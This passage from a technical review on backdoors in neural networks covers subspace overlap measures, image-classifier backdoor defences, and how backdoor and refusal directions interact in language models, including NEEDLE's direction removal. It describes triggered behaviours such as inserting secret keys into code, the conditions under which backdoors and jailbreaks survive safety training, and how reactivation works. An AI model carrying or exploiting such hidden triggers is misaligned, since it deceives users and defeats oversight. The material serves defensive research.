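*Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026) gives the full distribution, a beta distribution with parameters *k*/2 and (*d* − *k*)/2. For *k* = 100 dimensions out of *d* = 4,096, its standard deviation is 0.34 percentage points, so almost all random directions fall between 1.5% and 3.5%. When *k* is small, the distribution is strongly skewed. With *k* = 1, the median is less than half the mean, so a typical random direction looks "below chance" compared with the mean.

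The overlap expected by chance depends on the measure. The average squared cosine between two random *k*-dimensional subspaces is also *k*/*d*. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum of squared cosines by the size of the smaller subspace, so if the sizes differ, the chance value is the larger size divided by *d*. *GCPO* (2026) measures overlap for weight changes and counts any part of a change that involves the chosen subspace on either the input or the output side. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and *k* = 100, chance is then 4.8%, about twice *k*/*d*.

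The overlap expected by chance can also be extremely small. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, trained a small transformer on four tasks with sequences of digits, such as copying and sorting. For each task, they found the few directions in weight space along which its gradients were strongest. The average overlap between tasks was only 0.11, but this was over a thousand times the chance value of about 0.00006. Further training on one task severely damaged performance on others, even when the overlap was below 0.10.

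Random directions are a weak control for a trigger, though, because real text does not move activations in random directions. A better control is to insert several tags that nobody trained the model to react to, calculate the difference of means for each, and measure their coverage the same way. If the trigger's coverage is no lower than theirs, the trigger is no more isolated than other unusual strings.

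### When the span is the whole space

With real data, the fine-tuning span is usually the whole space. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that every singular value of the activations in the *residual stream*, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, was more than 1% of the largest. For the attention layers' outputs, 74.7% of singular values exceeded that threshold.

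When the span is the whole space, every direction has a captured fraction of 100% at *k* = *d*, but the eigenvalues still differ widely. They are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so a direction whose singular value is 1% of the largest has an eigenvalue that is a ten-thousandth of the largest. Plain gradient descent would need at least 3,500 steps to halve the error along that direction. A developer can report either the captured fraction for several values of *k*, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, or the relative variance together with the largest eigenvalue.

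Too few samples can cause the opposite error, because a small sample always leaves some directions empty. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used a few dozen batches of data to estimate how many dimensions a task's gradients occupy in larger models. As a control, they replaced each gradient with random noise of the same length. The gradients occupied clearly fewer dimensions than the noise in Qwen-3B, but almost the same number in Qwen-7B. The same control works for activations. If noise with the same number of samples gives an equally low eigenvalue, the low coverage may come from the sample size.

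### The shared average

Activations in a language model often have a large mean, and the top eigenvector of *C* then points almost exactly along it. Any two datasets will appear to overlap heavily because they share this direction, even if their activations vary in completely different ways.

The average activation also affects relative variance. If we add (10, 0, 0) to all four training activations in the example, the first eigenvalue rises from 25 to 125 and the average eigenvalue from 10 to 43. The relative variance of *u* drops from 0.21 to 0.05, although the activations vary along *u* as much as before. If *u* had even a small component along the first axis, *u*ᵀ*Cu* would rise steeply.

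Subtracting the average activation before computing *C* solves this problem but also discards the constant component, which matters because it works like a bias. It is therefore best to report both the squared cosine between *u* and the average activation and the relative variance after subtracting the average. If only the squared cosine is high, training may suppress the behaviour through a constant shift while hardly changing the trigger's contribution.

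### Directions that move

A measurement made before training describes the model at that moment. To test how long such a measurement stays valid, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained their small transformer on one task until it lost another, then retrained it on all four tasks to recover the lost one. Within 100 steps, the overlap between a task's current gradient directions and its original ones fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17.

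They repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters on DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. The gradient directions measured just before retraining captured only about 15% of the weight change during recovery, while the span of the first ten training steps captured about 77%. Yet training restricted to the first subspace recovered almost as much accuracy as unrestricted training, while training restricted to the second recovered very little. They attributed this to the artificial restriction and drew no conclusion from it, but it still shows that the share of a weight change inside a subspace is a poor guide to how much accuracy training within that subspace can recover.

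These experiments concern directions in weight space, so they don't measure how fast a trigger direction moves in activation space. Features may be more stable. *Feature Drift* (2026) compared base models with their chat versions and found that sparse autoencoders trained on the base model reconstructed both models' activations about equally well. Fine-tuning had mainly changed which inputs activated the existing features. For instance, some features began responding to harmful instructions, and interventions confirmed that these features influenced refusals. A trigger direction could therefore stay the same while its coverage changed, because ordinary prompts had begun to activate it.

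Directions can also change while the weights stay fixed. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports large changes within a single conversation. A direction estimated from single prompts may therefore be wrong for a behaviour that appears only after several turns, such as Gemma's expressions of distress.

A measurement at the start of training is most reliable for a short run on similar kinds of input. In a longer run, the developer can repeat it every hundred steps or so, re-estimating both *C* and *u* each time. This shows how coverage is changing, but it cannot predict the next hundred steps with certainty.

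### Directions that separate inputs without causing the behaviour

A direction can perfectly distinguish triggered from ordinary inputs without contributing to the hidden behaviour. For example, one direction might encode that a prompt begins with an unusual string, while another determines the model's response.

An *ablation* test checks for this by subtracting from each activation its projection onto *u*. Kim and colleagues edited the weights to make the equivalent change permanent, and tried directions estimated at different tokens. In a backdoored Gemma model, removing the direction estimated over all the response tokens reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5.5%. Removing the direction estimated at the last prompt token left the rate at 100%, even though both directions came from the same kind of comparison. In a backdoored Qwen model, the rate was 2.5% with the response direction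 removed and 9% with the prompt direction removed, so the effect of token position depends on the model.

Ablation needs a control as well, since any large enough disturbance can change a model's behaviour. When Kim and colleagues removed a refusal direction from Gemma, refusals of a set of harmful requests fell from 95% to 48%. Disturbances of the same size along three random directions also reduced refusals, to between 73% and 92%, so only the difference from these controls is evidence about the refusal direction itself.

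A direction that passes this test may still matter more or less than its coverage suggests. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how small changes to the first layer's input affect the final activation in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that only about seven of 4,096 directions had a substantial effect. Ponkshe and colleagues found something similar for weight changes when they projected fine-tuning updates onto the strongest directions of an earlier alignment update and onto random subspaces of equal dimension. Both projections kept about the same share of the update's squared norm, but the first had a greater effect on the model's behaviour. A coverage figure is therefore most useful for comparing the same direction under different datasets, because the direction's influence on the output starts out the same.

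### When the trigger is unknown

A defender who does not know the trigger has no labelled examples from which to compute a difference of means or train a probe. Unlabelled data helps only if it contains enough triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to a backdoored model's activations. The method separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10.

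If the original model is available, the weight difference still provides candidate directions. A defender can compute all 40 of Zhong and Raghunathan's directions for each layer without any triggered inputs, then check which ones the safety data barely cover. Most candidates will be unrelated to a backdoor, because the weight difference includes everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. To find out which candidate matters, the defender needs an input that activates it. Similarly, the detector cannot find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the conversations it examines. For cases where the original model is unavailable, Zhong and Raghunathan tried using the singular vectors of the backdoored weights, which worked perfectly on some models but was close to random guessing on others.

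A defender with only the backdoored model and the safety data can still compute *C*. The smallest eigenvalue of *C* is a lower limit on *u*ᵀ*Cu* for every trigger direction in that layer. In the three-input example, no direction can have a relative variance below 0.1. In a real layer, the smallest eigenvalue may be a ten-thousandth of the largest or less, so this guarantee is usually too weak to be very useful. But the defender can compare two candidate safety datasets and choose the one whose *C* has fewer very small eigenvalues.

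## Backdoored image classifiers: separate and mixed features

Researchers studied the separability assumption closely in image classifiers before turning to language models. In the usual experiment, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in one corner, to a fraction of the training images (the *poisoning rate*) and labels those images as a single target class. The trained classifier labels ordinary images correctly but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the target class. The defender has the classifier and some clean images but doesn't know the trigger.

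Most of these experiments use a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the target class.

### The angle between clean and backdoor gradients

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, noticed that classifiers learn a backdoor long before they learn the ordinary task. With a corner patch, the attack success rate was 100% after 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on clean images was 71%. They therefore treated the rest of training as if it were fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data.

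Their theorem uses the same first-order approximation as the gradient kernel. If clean training moves the weights at right angles to the output's gradient on a triggered image, the output on that image stays the same. To test how closely this condition holds, they averaged the loss gradient over 1,024 clean images and over 1,024 triggered ones, then measured the angle between the two averages, which they call *orthogonality*. They count about 70° as orthogonal in practice. That is a loose standard, because two random vectors with about 11 million entries, the number of weights in ResNet-18, would almost always be within a tenth of a degree of 90°.

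To compute their other measure, *linearity*, they added random noise to the inputs of the neurons that respond most strongly to triggered images and measured how well a linear formula predicted the change in each layer's output. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. A strong trigger can push neurons far above zero, where ResNet-18's non-linear step has no effect, so the path from trigger to output is almost linear.

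The table shows seven of the 13 attacks for which they report both scores, and gives each attack's success rate after two defences. *Fine-pruning* deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then fine-tunes the rest. *NAD* trains the classifier to match a teacher model's attention patterns on clean images. Before either defence, all seven success rates were at least 94%.

| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Linearity | Success after fine-pruning | Success after NAD |
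|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 79° | 0.99 | 2% | 1% |
| Lira | Invisible noise | 73° | 1.00 | 60% | 100% |
| SIG | Faint stripes | 72° | 0.77 | 79% | 96% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 65° | 0.82 | 2% | 1% |
| Instagram | Photo filter | 62° | 0.82 | 1% | 2% |
| Reflection | Blended reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 100% | 99% |
| Composite | Combination of ordinary features | 43° | 0.68 | 91% | 94% |

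Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences fail mainly on attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. Reflection and Composite fit this pattern, but Lira resists both fine-pruning and NAD despite high scores, and WaNet and Instagram are easy to remove despite lower scores. Across all 13 attacks, the rank correlation between a smaller angle and a higher attack success rate after defence is only 0.17 for fine-pruning and 0.26 for NAD.

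A comparison using the same patch supports their conclusion better. When the patch worked only on images from one class, the angle fell from 79° to between 47° and 50°, and the attack's success rate after fine-pruning rose from 1% to between 7% and 50%, depending on the class. A classifier that reacts to the patch only on cats has to use its ordinary cat features, so a defender cannot simply delete the neurons responsible.

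These results can be consistent with the theorem that orthogonality protects a backdoor, because the theorem concerns ordinary training on clean images. Fine-pruning instead targets neurons that clean images don't activate, and a backdoor's neurons are easier to find when they are separate. The theorem also doesn't imply that clean training erases a backdoor when the angle is small. If the gradient for triggered images is computed with the attacker's labels, an angle below 90° means that a small step to improve clean accuracy also strengthens the backdoor. Composite's angle of 43° would then help explain why it survives.

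Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier for 10 passes on poisoned data and then for 100 passes on clean data alone. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%. The clean images must have produced substantial error signals for accuracy to improve that much, so a lack of error does not explain why the backdoor survived. The result is good evidence for the geometric argument, although the experiment covers only the corner patch.

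### Fine-tuning at different poisoning rates

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that how well clean fine-tuning works depends heavily on the poisoning rate. They planted backdoors with four attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 20%, and then trained the classifiers on clean images. For three of the attacks, both full fine-tuning and linear probing, which trains only the last layer, worked at rates of 10% and above. Linear probing lowered the attack success rate to below 5% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, both methods generally failed.

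To find out why, Min and colleagues made two-dimensional plots of the features entering the last layer, using an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. The triggered images formed their own cluster at a poisoning rate of 10%, but were mixed with clean images of the target class at 1%. Such plots can distort distances, and these cover only one attack, so the researchers also tried forcing the features to change.

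FT-init and FE-tuning both start by replacing the last layer's weights with random ones. FT-init then trains the whole network, while FE-tuning freezes the random last layer and trains only the earlier layers. The table gives averages over four attacks at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%.

| Method | Last layer | Earlier layers | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Unchanged | Unchanged | 94.7% | 89.9% |
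| Linear probing | Trained from old weights | Frozen | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | Trained from old weights | Trained | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| FT-init | Trained from random weights | Trained | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| FE-tuning | Random and frozen | Trained | 91.8% | 15.1% |

FE-tuning can disable most of these backdoors using clean images, without any example of the trigger. Its advantage over full fine-tuning cannot come from the initial coverage, because both methods start with the same earlier layers and the same kind of clean data. The advantage probably comes from the error signal. The original classifier already labels most clean images correctly, so full fine-tuning has little to correct. FE-tuning replaces the last layer with a random one, which gets most of the images wrong, and freezes it, so only the earlier layers can correct the errors. In FT-init, the last layer can also adapt,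 so the earlier layers have less to correct. Min and colleagues also tried freezing the original last layer and training the rest, but found that the features did not change enough.

Their final method, *feature shift tuning*, starts from a random last layer and trains the whole network. It adds a loss penalty proportional to the inner product of the new and old last-layer weights, which discourages the new layer from resembling the old one. The method also fixes the length of the new weights so that training cannot lower the penalty by making them larger. The earlier layers therefore have to produce features that suit a different last layer. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by one point. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

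Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, also found that backdoor removal depends on which layers are trained. When they fine-tuned the whole network on clean images, the success rates of four attacks fell from 100% to between 4% and 5%, but clean accuracy dropped by 4 to 7 percentage points. Training only the last layer with stochastic gradient descent left success rates at 94% to 98%.

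Training the same layer with *natural gradient descent* lowered the rates to between 0.4% and 2.6%. This method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which enlarges steps in directions where the data have little effect on the output. One explanation is that the clean images only weakly covered the trigger's direction in the last layer, so ordinary gradient descent changed it too slowly. The learning rates fit this explanation, since Karim and colleagues used 0.01, while Min and colleagues used 0.3 to 0.7 for linear probing and succeeded at high poisoning rates.

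Karim and colleagues argue instead that a backdoored classifier sits at a sharp minimum, where small weight changes steeply raise the loss on clean images, and that moving to a flatter minimum removes the backdoor. For the corner patch, natural gradient descent reduced their measure of sharpness from 574 to 2.8. The methods that disabled the backdoor all ended at flat minima, but this doesn't show that flatness was the cause.

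### Separate early, mixed late

According to the geometric argument, a backdoor survives clean training when its features are separate from the clean features. Min and colleagues instead attribute the failures of fine-tuning to mixed features. Both explanations can be right if the features are separate in the early layers and mixed by the last one.

Suppose the target class is "airplane" and the last layer receives three features, for airplanes, frogs and the trigger. In the mixed case, the earlier layers turn a frog with a patch into (1, 0, 0), the same features as an airplane, so no last layer can give the two images different labels. The clean data cover the airplane direction well, but with correctly labelled airplanes, so training preserves the last layer's response to it. To repair the classifier, training has to change the earlier layers that turn the patch into an airplane feature,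 where clean images may barely activate the patch's direction.

In the separate case, a frog with a patch has the features (0, 1, 1). Suppose the last layer computes the airplane score minus the frog score with the weights (5, −5, 12). An airplane then gets 5, a frog −5 and a frog with a patch 7. Clean images never activate the third feature, so gradient descent leaves its weight at 12. But if training lowers the frog weight to −13, the frog with a patch gets −1 and the classifier labels it correctly. Linear probing can therefore suppress the behaviour even though the trigger still adds 12. Features in separate clusters can also overlap in direction, and then training on clean images would change the trigger's weight too.

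The effect of the poisoning rate supports this reading. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a patch, the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients was 78° at a poisoning rate of 1%, 79° at 10% and 80° at 50%. Min and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning works at 10% but fails at 1%. Mixing in the last layer can explain this difference, but the nearly constant gradient angle cannot. The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups trained their own classifiers and Min and colleagues did not measure gradient angles, but it does show that a backdoor can be mixed by one measure and separate by another.

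The failures at low poisoning rates are therefore weak evidence for the geometric argument. If missing coverage were the only obstacle, FE-tuning should have failed too, but it succeeded on most attacks. The exception was one attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, where 65% of triggered images still worked after FE-tuning. The experiment with 100 passes of clean training is better evidence, since the backdoor survived while the classifier was still correcting many errors.

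### Later tests of feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning did much worse when Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. After tuning, the corner patch still succeeded 100% of the time and another attack, Trojan, 80% of the time, although WaNet's success rate fell to 2%. This fits the geometric argument, because a patch feature that clean images never use could survive a change in the features they do use. However, differences in training settings may be responsible, because Min and colleagues reported that their method easily removed backdoors at poisoning rates of 10% to 30%.

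Iwahana and colleagues' own method deliberately covers the missing direction. For each class, they calculate the smallest single shift in the last layer's input that makes the classifier assign every clean image to that class. The shift is unusually small for the backdoor's target class, which lets them identify it. This shift also closely resembles the change that the real trigger causes. They then fine-tune the classifier to label clean images correctly both with and without the shift. The shifted examples activate roughly the same direction as the trigger and produce a large error. The method lowered the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 2.4%, compared with 39.9% for feature shift tuning. The corner patch remained the hardest to remove, with a success rate of 10.9%.

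A low attack success rate after repair does not show that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that classifiers repaired with existing methods quickly relearned their backdoors from very few poisoned images. An attacker could also reactivate a backdoor just by querying the repaired model. The paper attributes this to the repaired weights staying too close to the backdoored ones, and proposes extra training to move them further away.

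### Removing the trigger's direction

Two papers from 2026 test separability more directly by deleting a direction from the weights. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues studied image classifiers with the same basic architecture as language models. Because they knew the triggers, they could estimate each trigger direction by the difference of means. They changed the weights so that no layer could write to that direction. Across 33 classifiers, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%.

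The small loss of accuracy suggests that ordinary behaviour hardly depends on this direction. CIFAR-10 gives the most informative results, because a classifier that lost its target class completely would lose about 10 points of accuracy there, but only one point on a dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.5 points. However, the deletion did not fully restore normal behaviour, as the repaired classifiers labelled only 65% of triggered images correctly on average, perhaps partly because the triggers distort the images.

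In their tests of fixed-pattern triggers, adding the direction to the activations for all parts of the image switched the backdoor on from the earliest layers. Adding it only to the summary token, which the classifier uses for its final decision, had little effect until later layers. The trigger therefore starts as local features in parts of the image and affects the final decision only in later layers. This fits early separation, but it does not show that the trigger's features mix with the target class at the end.

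Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, come closest to testing the geometric argument itself. They studied models that answer questions about images. The attacker trains only a small adapter between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, so the inputs to the adapter's first layer stay fixed during training, as the one-layer proof requires.

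Yang and colleagues compared the five strongest input directions of the backdoored adapter's weight change with those of a cleanly trained one. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the principal angles between the two sets were below 30° for each of six attacks, but one was always above 70°. Continued fine-tuning on clean data left at least 93% of the weight change's squared size along this separate direction, and so did three other defences. The geometric argument predicts this for a direction that clean data barely cover, although the study compared weight changes and did not measure activation coverage.

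Deleting the separate direction from the weight change lowered the attack success rate to about zero. A defender can do this without knowing the trigger if they have the original adapter and a few clean examples. Training a copy of the original adapter for as few as two steps identified almost the same direction as a fully trained clean adapter did.

When Yang and colleagues kept only the separate direction and deleted the rest of the weight change, the attack success rate was also low. The backdoor therefore depends on both the separate direction and directions that ordinary behaviour also depends on. Clean training could suppress the backdoor by changing only the shared directions.

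## Safety, refusal and backdoor directions in language models

Safety data for language models consist largely of harmful requests paired with refusals. Training on these data should therefore act mainly along the directions a model uses to recognise and refuse such requests. If a backdoor relies on the same directions, safety training might affect it. Researchers have measured which directions safety training acts along and how much backdoor directions overlap with refusal directions, but mostly in separate studies.

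### Changes that mainly affect unsafe prompts

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied safety training using an artificial language. Each prompt combines a task with some content, and the combination determines whether the prompt is unsafe, just as "design" is harmless in a request about a bicycle but not in one about a bomb. They taught a small transformer to carry out the tasks, then trained it to answer unsafe prompts with a single "null" token. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO (a form of preference training) and unlearning, which also makes the unwanted answer less probable.

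Subtracting a layer's old weights from its new ones gives the change made by the training. In the model's last block, the activations of unsafe prompts had large components along the 15 strongest input directions of this change, so the change affected these activations strongly. It had almost no effect on safe prompts.

Lack of coverage can't explain this, because the training data also contained safe prompts. Suppose a layer receives (1, 0) for safe prompts and (1, 1) for unsafe ones, and its weights are (4, 0), so both get a "comply" score of 4. The training target is 4 for safe prompts and 0 for unsafe ones. The first step lowers both weights, but this creates an error on the safe prompts, which pushes the first weight back up. Training ends at (4, −4). The net change is only in the second weight, although the first input is active in every example.

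If a backdoor depends on directions that the model also needs for ordinary answers, ordinary examples in the safety data may protect the backdoor, because they can keep fine-tuning from changing those directions.

In the same toy layer, an unsafe prompt altered so that its activation is (1, 0.1) would still score 3.6, and the model would comply. Jain and colleagues found this pattern in jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a model's refusals. The activations of successful jailbreaks resembled those of safe prompts, and the weight change from safety training had little effect on them. After one version of DPO training, the most effective kind of jailbreak worked 97.2% of the time and the least effective 31.5%. One kind of jailbreak replaced a familiar task token with an equivalent one absent from the safety data, much like translating a harmful request into another language.

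Increasing the weight change beyond what training had produced made the model trained by supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks, and it still performed well on safe prompts. This result is better evidence than the correlation alone that the weight change causes the refusals.

The artificial language is far simpler than English, so they also compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. In the chat models, the two kinds of instruction formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. But the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, so safety training may not account for all the separation.

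### One dominant refusal direction and several smaller ones

In the artificial language, safety training made the activations of unsafe prompts vary mainly along one direction. Pan, Liu and colleagues looked for similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025). They trained the model to refuse harmful requests written as jailbreaks, using data in which half of the prompts were harmless. The model's average harmfulness score fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

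For each layer, they recorded the activation at the first generated token before and after this training. They then fitted the linear map that best turned the old activations into the new ones and subtracted the identity matrix, the map that leaves every activation unchanged. The strongest singular directions of the resulting matrix show which parts of an activation led to the largest shifts.

With supervised fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the shift in each of the first ten layers. The number of important directions peaked around layer 20 and dropped back to one at the last layer. With DPO, the number kept rising through the last layer.

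In the later layers, the strongest direction predicted well whether the model would refuse. Removing layer 25's strongest direction eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. Several weaker directions at layer 14 responded to the wording of particular jailbreaks, such as an imaginary scenario or a mention of ChatGPT. When Pan and colleagues removed the sixth-strongest direction at that layer, the model stopped refusing jailbreaks that combine an imaginary scenario with a request for a cheerful opening, but it still refused the other types.

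Safety training on particular prompts can teach a model to recognise the wording of those prompts, and some of its refusals depend on that wording. If a trigger never occurs in the data, training can't teach the model to recognise it. The shifts that training produces are a poor place to look for an existing backdoor because, as Pan and colleagues point out, they need not include features that the model already had.

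### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

If safety occupied a separate region of the network, developers could protect it during later fine-tuning by keeping weight changes out of that region. Safety training would also not reach a backdoor outside it. Some evidence suggests such a region exists. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that gradients from safety examples concentrate in a few directions in weight space, while gradients from maths and code spread over many more.

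Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a distinct safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and treated the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate subspace. They also built candidates by fine-tuning the base models on safe responses only. They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on maths problems, harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful examples.

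Fine-tuning on the mixture raised Qwen-2.5 1.5B's maths accuracy from 47% to 60% and its harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of this weight change in the strongest half of the candidate directions gave an accuracy of 55% and a harmfulness of 1.80. Keeping the part in the same number of random directions gave 52% and 1.68. The strongest candidate directions therefore had more influence than random ones on maths as well as harmfulness.

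Deleting the candidate directions from a weight change did not selectively reduce harmfulness. Compared with deleting random directions, it reduced accuracy faster and harmfulness at about the same rate.

To check whether another subspace was specific to safety, the researchers compared the strongest directions of the weight changes themselves. A safety subspace should appear in the changes from both alignment training and harmful fine-tuning, since the two affect safety in opposite ways. But the largest overlap in the aligned models was between the changes from training on maths and on harmful answers, and in the safety-tuned models it was between the changes from training on maths and from safety training.

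Ponkshe and colleagues ran a similar test on activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of maths problems and two of harmful text. At layers 65% to 90% of the way through the models, activations from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the maths problems. They conclude that no linear subspace, in weights or activations, captures safety on its own.

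These results are consistent with the evidence for a dominant refusal direction. Two sets of activations that share 99 of their 100 strongest directions have an overlap score of 0.99, but the one direction they don't share could still determine whether the model refuses. The overlap measure for activations also doesn't subtract their average, so a component common to all prompts may account for part of the score. The results are evidence against a large region reserved for safety, but they leave open whether a few directions matter much more for refusal than for anything else.

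### The overlap between backdoors and refusal

Kim and colleagues compared backdoor directions with refusal directions in the same models. They used LoRA to plant backdoors in Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" in the prompt or a sentence before the prompt giving the current year. When triggered, a model would insult the user, refuse a harmless request with a fixed sentence, or insert a secret key into code the user requested. Two triggers and three behaviours gave six backdoors per model.

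Their removal method, NEEDLE, first estimates a backdoor direction at each layer from 12 to 34, using the adjusted difference of means described earlier. It averages over all the tokens in each response and then over responses, so long responses don't count for more.

The main refusal direction is calculated from 100 refused responses to harmful prompts, each matched with a compliant response to a different prompt in the same category. It is the difference between the averages of the two groups, made orthogonal to their midpoint. Further directions come from the difference within each matched pair, after subtracting the average difference and removing any component along the midpoint or the main direction. The three strongest singular directions of what remains, together with the main direction, form a *refusal subspace* with a *rank* (number of dimensions) of four.

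The three extra directions affect behaviour. At a middle layer of Gemma, removing only these three reduced refusals from 95% to 27%, and removing all four directions reduced them to 18%. Random disturbances of the same size as the four-direction removal left refusals at 56% to 81%. In Qwen, removing all four reduced refusals from 96% to 44%, while the random disturbances left them at 73% to 81%.

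The table gives the cosine between each backdoor direction and the main refusal direction (rank 1) or the whole subspace (rank 4), averaged over the edited layers.

| Triggered behaviour | Gemma, rank 1 | Gemma, rank 4 | Qwen, rank 1 | Qwen, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Fixed refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

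A random direction in a space with a few thousand dimensions would have a cosine of only 0.03 or 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace, so all three behaviours overlap with refusal more than chance would predict. The refusal subspace captures about 35% of the insult direction in Qwen and 3% of the secret key direction. Most of the insult's overlap lies outside the main refusal direction, so comparing it with that direction alone would have missed most of the overlap. Expanding the subspace from four to ten dimensions raised the cosines by only 0.03 to 0.11.

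These figures may reflect the backdoors' responses more than their triggers. For the insult backdoor, the researchers compared activations over an insulting response with activations over a normal one. When they translated the resulting direction into words, the top results included "stupid" and "idiot". An insult in place of an answer resembles a refusal because neither helps the user, and this similarity could produce some overlap even if the model recognises the trigger along a completely separate direction. The same problem is more obvious for the fixed-refusal backdoor, which is why NEEDLE uses the same-response comparison described earlier for it.

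An average over layers can also hide large differences between them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a trigger during pretraining, three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French. At layers 3 to 7, attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, gather the trigger into the last token's activation. At most of the middle and later layers, a classifier trained on natural text labels this activation as English, yet disrupting it at any of these layers stops the switch. The last layer then turns the signal into French, contributing about 63% of the total effect.

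Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the model's ordinary representation of French. The evidence is limited, because the direction for French is unstable at layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden. The trigger also shares components with ordinary language processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for the output language in three Gaperon models. The two sets shared three to six heads (overlap scores of 0.18 to 0.43). A backdoor can therefore look separate in one layer's activations and still depend on parts of the network that ordinary behaviour uses.

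### Removing a backdoor direction without weakening refusals

If a backdoor shares directions with refusal, deleting its direction from the weights should also weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues tested this on 749 harmful prompts. Before any edit, Gemma with the insult backdoor gave harmful answers to 47.5% of them. Deleting only the backdoor direction nearly eliminated the attack, but it also raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. In Qwen, the share rose by 13 points.

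NEEDLE changes the edit so that refusal stays the same. Let **b** be the backdoor direction and *R* a matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions. The part of **b** outside the refusal subspace is **u** = **b** − *RR*ᵀ**b**. For each weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, the new matrix is

*W* − **u**(**b**ᵀ*W*)/‖**u**‖²

The new matrix has no output along **b** because **b** · **u** = ‖**u**‖². Its output along every refusal direction is unchanged because **u** is orthogonal to all of them.

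For example, if the refusal subspace is the horizontal axis and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), then **u** = (0, 0.8). A layer output of (2, 1) has a component of 2 along the backdoor direction. Deleting that component in the ordinary way gives (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE's edit gives (2, −1.5), which is also orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8) but keeps the refusal component at 2.

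However, this edit is larger than ordinary deletion, moving the output by 2.5 instead of 2. The ratio grows as the overlap increases, and at a cosine of 0.86 the edit is about twice as large.

Editing one layer changes the inputs to the next, so preserving the refusal components exactly within each layer isn't enough. NEEDLE therefore edits the layers in order. After each edit, it fits a small correction that restores the original refusal components on a set of sample responses without adding anything along the backdoor direction.

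In Gemma, protecting only the main refusal direction cut the increase in harmful answers from 14.0 points to 11.6. Protecting all four directions in a single pass cut it to 7.1, and the full method cut it to 5.8. The improvement from protecting more directions is good evidence that shared refusal directions caused much of the damage, although this comparison covers only one backdoor in one model.

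The next table compares NEEDLE with four other defences, all of which use fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning uses 100 ordinary prompts and responses. Overwrite Supervised Fine-tuning uses the same 100 examples with the trigger added to each prompt. CROW penalises large changes in an activation's direction from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses them, and then fine-tunes. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over both models and both triggers.

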